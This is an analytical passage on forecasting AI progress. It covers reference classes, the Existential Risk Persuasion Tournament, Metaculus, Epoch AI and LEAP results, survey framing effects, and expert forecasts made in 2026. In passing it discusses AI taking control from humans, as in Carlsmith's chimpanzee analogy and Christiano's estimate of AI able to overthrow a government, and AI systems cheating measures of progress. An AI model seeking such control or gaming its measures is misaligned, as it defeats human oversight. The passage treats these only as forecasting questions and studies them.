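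The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Developments on the scale of the Industrial Revolution seem more relevant if AGI would have a similar effect, but Davidson's estimate assumes that only two have ever occurred. The estimate is also only an upper limit on the probability of AGI, since other developments could also transform society.

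Other writers compare advanced AI with a new species. In the version Carlsmith discusses, the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, mainly because humans are more intelligent, so chimpanzees would have been wise to think carefully before creating humans. This comparison is about what AI might do, not when it will arrive, and it provides no base rate. If the rise of humans is the only case, the rule of succession gives a 67% chance that the next more intelligent species will also take control. But the rule gives 50% before any cases are observed, so this one case has raised the figure by only about 17 percentage points.

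Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but points out two weaknesses. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, while people can shape many aspects of the AI systems they build. The second difference affects the process that would produce the outcome, so it is a strong reason not to borrow a number from the chimpanzees. But it doesn't show that people will use their influence well, and Carlsmith's third and fourth stages largely estimate whether they will.

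Sceptics often class AI forecasts with failed predictions about technology. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt, writing that his argument seemed like one very specific way the future could go and that such visions are usually wrong. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's median of 2050, published in 2020, fits the rule exactly. But the rule is useless for predicting a date, because it would have given 2050 in 2020 and would give 2056 now.

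Failed predictions can be too early or too late. Moravec expected strong AI too early, but Yudkowsky notes that about two years before flight and nuclear weapons arrived, people said each was 50 years away. Someone who puts AI in this class therefore has a good reason to widen the range of possible dates, but needs a further argument to move the middle of that range later.

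## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since 2019, several organisations have collected numerical forecasts about AI, and enough of the outcomes are now known to check the forecasts against what happened. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. On other subjects, and on AI's effects outside the laboratory, their forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

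### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They also answered many questions with earlier deadlines. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants discussed their forecasts in teams. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

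By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
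| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. But in the same tournament, forecasters expected too much of two climate technologies.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
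|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

In every row of both tables, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field, and not only to knowledge of AI.

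The superforecasters' errors also went in opposite directions. If they had learned from the AI questions to expect more technological change, their climate forecasts would have been even worse.

Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

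Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute points out that the questions suited these rules, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

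Hadshar warned that there was little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy would extend to technical subjects like AI. In this tournament, superforecasters were still much more accurate than the public, though some of that advantage may have come from months of work in teams. They were no more accurate than people who knew the subject, or than someone simply extrapolating past trends.

### Four questions or one surprise

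If the four AI questions were independent, like four coin flips, the results would look like strong evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would occur, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts. The results would therefore favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

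But the questions are closely linked, because a general improvement in language models would raise scores on all three tests and also help at the Olympiad. At the extreme, one unexpected advance could have decided all four questions. The chance of all four results could then be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. In that case the evidence favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

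A ratio of 4 to 1 would probably be a reason to give the experts somewhat more weight on the next AI question, but it is too weak to show that superforecasting skill fails on AI in general. A tournament with forty questions about test scores could have had the same problem.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The institute hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed a great deal about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

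Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One reason is that the participants most and least concerned about AI showed what the tournament's original report called "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same forecast for 2024, the result can't show which of them is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. They may differ from the others in how dangerous they think the world is, and a question about the price of hydrogen doesn't measure that.

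The missing correlation is therefore not evidence that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Testing whether skill helps over long periods requires scoring the long-range forecasts themselves.

For dates after 2030, the institute instead rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, who numbered only five. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. They had no such advantage in predicting the experts.

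The experts may also have been an unusual sample. Readers discussing the announcement pointed out that, according to the report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common.

A survey after the tournament makes it possible to check forecasts for consistency before their outcomes are known. The superforecasters who answered it had given a median extinction risk from AI of 0.225% by 2100. They put the risk at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. The total risk can't be lower than the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by 1%, so anyone who holds both views must put that chance at no more than 22.5%, though group medians need not obey this limit exactly. A superforecaster who now thinks AGI by 2070 is 60% likely must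 either raise the total risk to at least 0.6% or lower the 1% estimate.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Other forecasts that have come due

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined an earlier set of 111 questions, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Forecasters on Metaculus had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, but had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

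Prieto also compared these forecasts with others on Metaculus. A score of 0 on the site's scale for numerical forecasts means doing no better than complete uncertainty. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 30% of them scored 0 or below. The average for all resolved numerical questions was 2.17. Forecasters on the site seem to have lost much of their usual advantage over complete uncertainty when the subject was AI. The AI questions may also have been harder, since some looked more than six years ahead.

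A later group did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people. The website AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
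|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks and badly wrong only on Cybench. Forecasting was somewhat easier because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey.

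The respondents were less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date, but most of it came from the assumed growth rate. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the figure was about 0.6%.

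People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast one year's benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Epoch AI suggests that these scores can't settle the dispute because someone may expect them to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when machines will be able to do most jobs.

### The expert panel's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a fixed group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a single median.

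AI progress has already overtaken some of the panel's forecasts. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. Because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, the jump is less impressive than it looks in percentages.

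In spring 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, on METR's measure of task length. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI systems had made 84% of the expected gain with more than seven months of the year left.

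However, early results like these are biased. A forecast for the end of 2030 can prove too low as soon as progress exceeds it, but nobody can know that it was too high until then. The first errors to appear will therefore nearly always be underestimates, even if the panel's forecasts turn out to be right on average.

### A base rate for famous problems

In August and September 2025, the panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

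Many of the people who gave low forecasts cited a base rate. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, which suggests a 4% chance each year. If every year is independent and each deadline is the end of the year, the chance of at least one solution is about 9% by 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' first two medians are almost the same as these figures. That may be partly a coincidence, because many of those who gave high forecasts ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They instead cited recent progress on mathematical benchmarks and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

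About a year after the survey, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that this took 88 hours. The rules of the prize for solving the problem require at least two years between publication and an award, so any forecast about the prize would take longer to resolve.

One event can't show that 10% was the wrong probability, but forecasters already had a reason to doubt the base rate. It was based on 25 years in which people did the work, and the question was about a different way of producing solutions. The rate would have been a reasonable guide to how often human mathematicians would succeed without AI. For AI, a forecaster needed a record of how quickly the systems were improving at mathematics. Forecasters who gave high probabilities cited benchmarks, which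 were at least a record of that kind, though some experts reasonably objected that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and use known techniques.

### How wording changes the numbers

All these comparisons assume that a stated probability reflects what the forecaster believes. In surveys about AI, the probability people give can depend heavily on how the question is worded, which psychologists call a framing effect.

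The research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when the same will be true of every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yet the median answer for occupations was 69 years later. Anyone who quotes just one of these dates as the experts' forecast is choosing between two very different forecasts.

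The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger effect when it surveyed the public about extinction. Some people answered in percentages. Others saw examples of unlikely events and then answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement noted that the estimates in odds were about a million times lower. A change of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

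An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less, because most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader replied that the effect could be much smaller and still matter. If odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold, their 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000. Nobody had tested the effect on experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, the tournament's smallest probabilities are better evidence of how participants ranked the risks than of how large the risks are.

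Even the people who design a survey can misread its results. The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, but it had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. An expert who was sure that the full scenario would not occur could still answer 23% if they expected that many panellists to consider it the closest description. After readers noticed the difference, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

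In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for AGI is 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance, so multiplying each probability that depends on it by 80% gives the overall forecast.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
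| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts therefore put the date by which AGI is more likely than not some years after 2050. This question is also about whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, under a definition that covers only non-physical work.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The superforecasters have become less sceptical since 2022. In the same survey, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expected AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Over the previous nine months, both groups had raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

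Panellists answered that survey in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. By November, several well-known forecasters expected much faster progress. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

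The main precedent for this forecast is mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they could barely solve problems from high school competitions, and in 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. A year later, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Patel expects AI research to follow the same path because it also consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable answers. For example, a laboratory can try a new training method and measure whether the model improves.

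Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is choosing a measure that AI systems can't satisfy by cheating. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* by pointing to measures such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Methods that improve one ability also tend to improve others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation. Patel admits that progress has been uneven, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as Patel's video editor.

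That admission illustrates the reference class problem. AI systems have attempted both mathematics and video editing, and the two lead to very different forecasts. Patel has a good argument that AI research is more like mathematics, because its results are easier to measure than the quality of a video. But critics like Wu dispute how much of AI research can be measured this way, and the speed of progress in mathematics doesn't resolve this dispute.

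Ege Erdil, who helped to develop the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu had said that AGI would take another three decades, so even he now seems to expect faster progress.

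Erdil mainly doubts whether the feedback loop would last long enough if the supply of computer chips and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Believers in the loop imagine about ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal speed. The best available measurement is much lower. According to Patel, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Patel treats this as an early sign of the explosion, but it is also consistent with Erdil's view, since one doubling doesn't show whether another will follow.

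In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects AI systems to become superhuman at the engineering behind large experiments within a few years. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it would make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in the debate, is at the other end of the range, as is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano discusses a one in three chance of extremely powerful AI within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

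| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 40% by 2050 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | The same event | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | Expected by 2030 |
| Christiano | AI is powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows its development | 1 in 3 within a year |

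The recent changes of mind are not independent evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response to the same METR report, and Patel had interviewed both Kokotajlo and Christiano. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. His date for AGI moved later during 2025, but he now thinks AI will probably automate AI research completely in 2027. A single reversal like this does not prove overreaction.

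Erdil and Kokotajlo both gave a probability for an intelligence explosion before 2029. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 50%, an explosion by then would favour his forecast over Erdil's by 2.5 to 1, and no explosion would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1.
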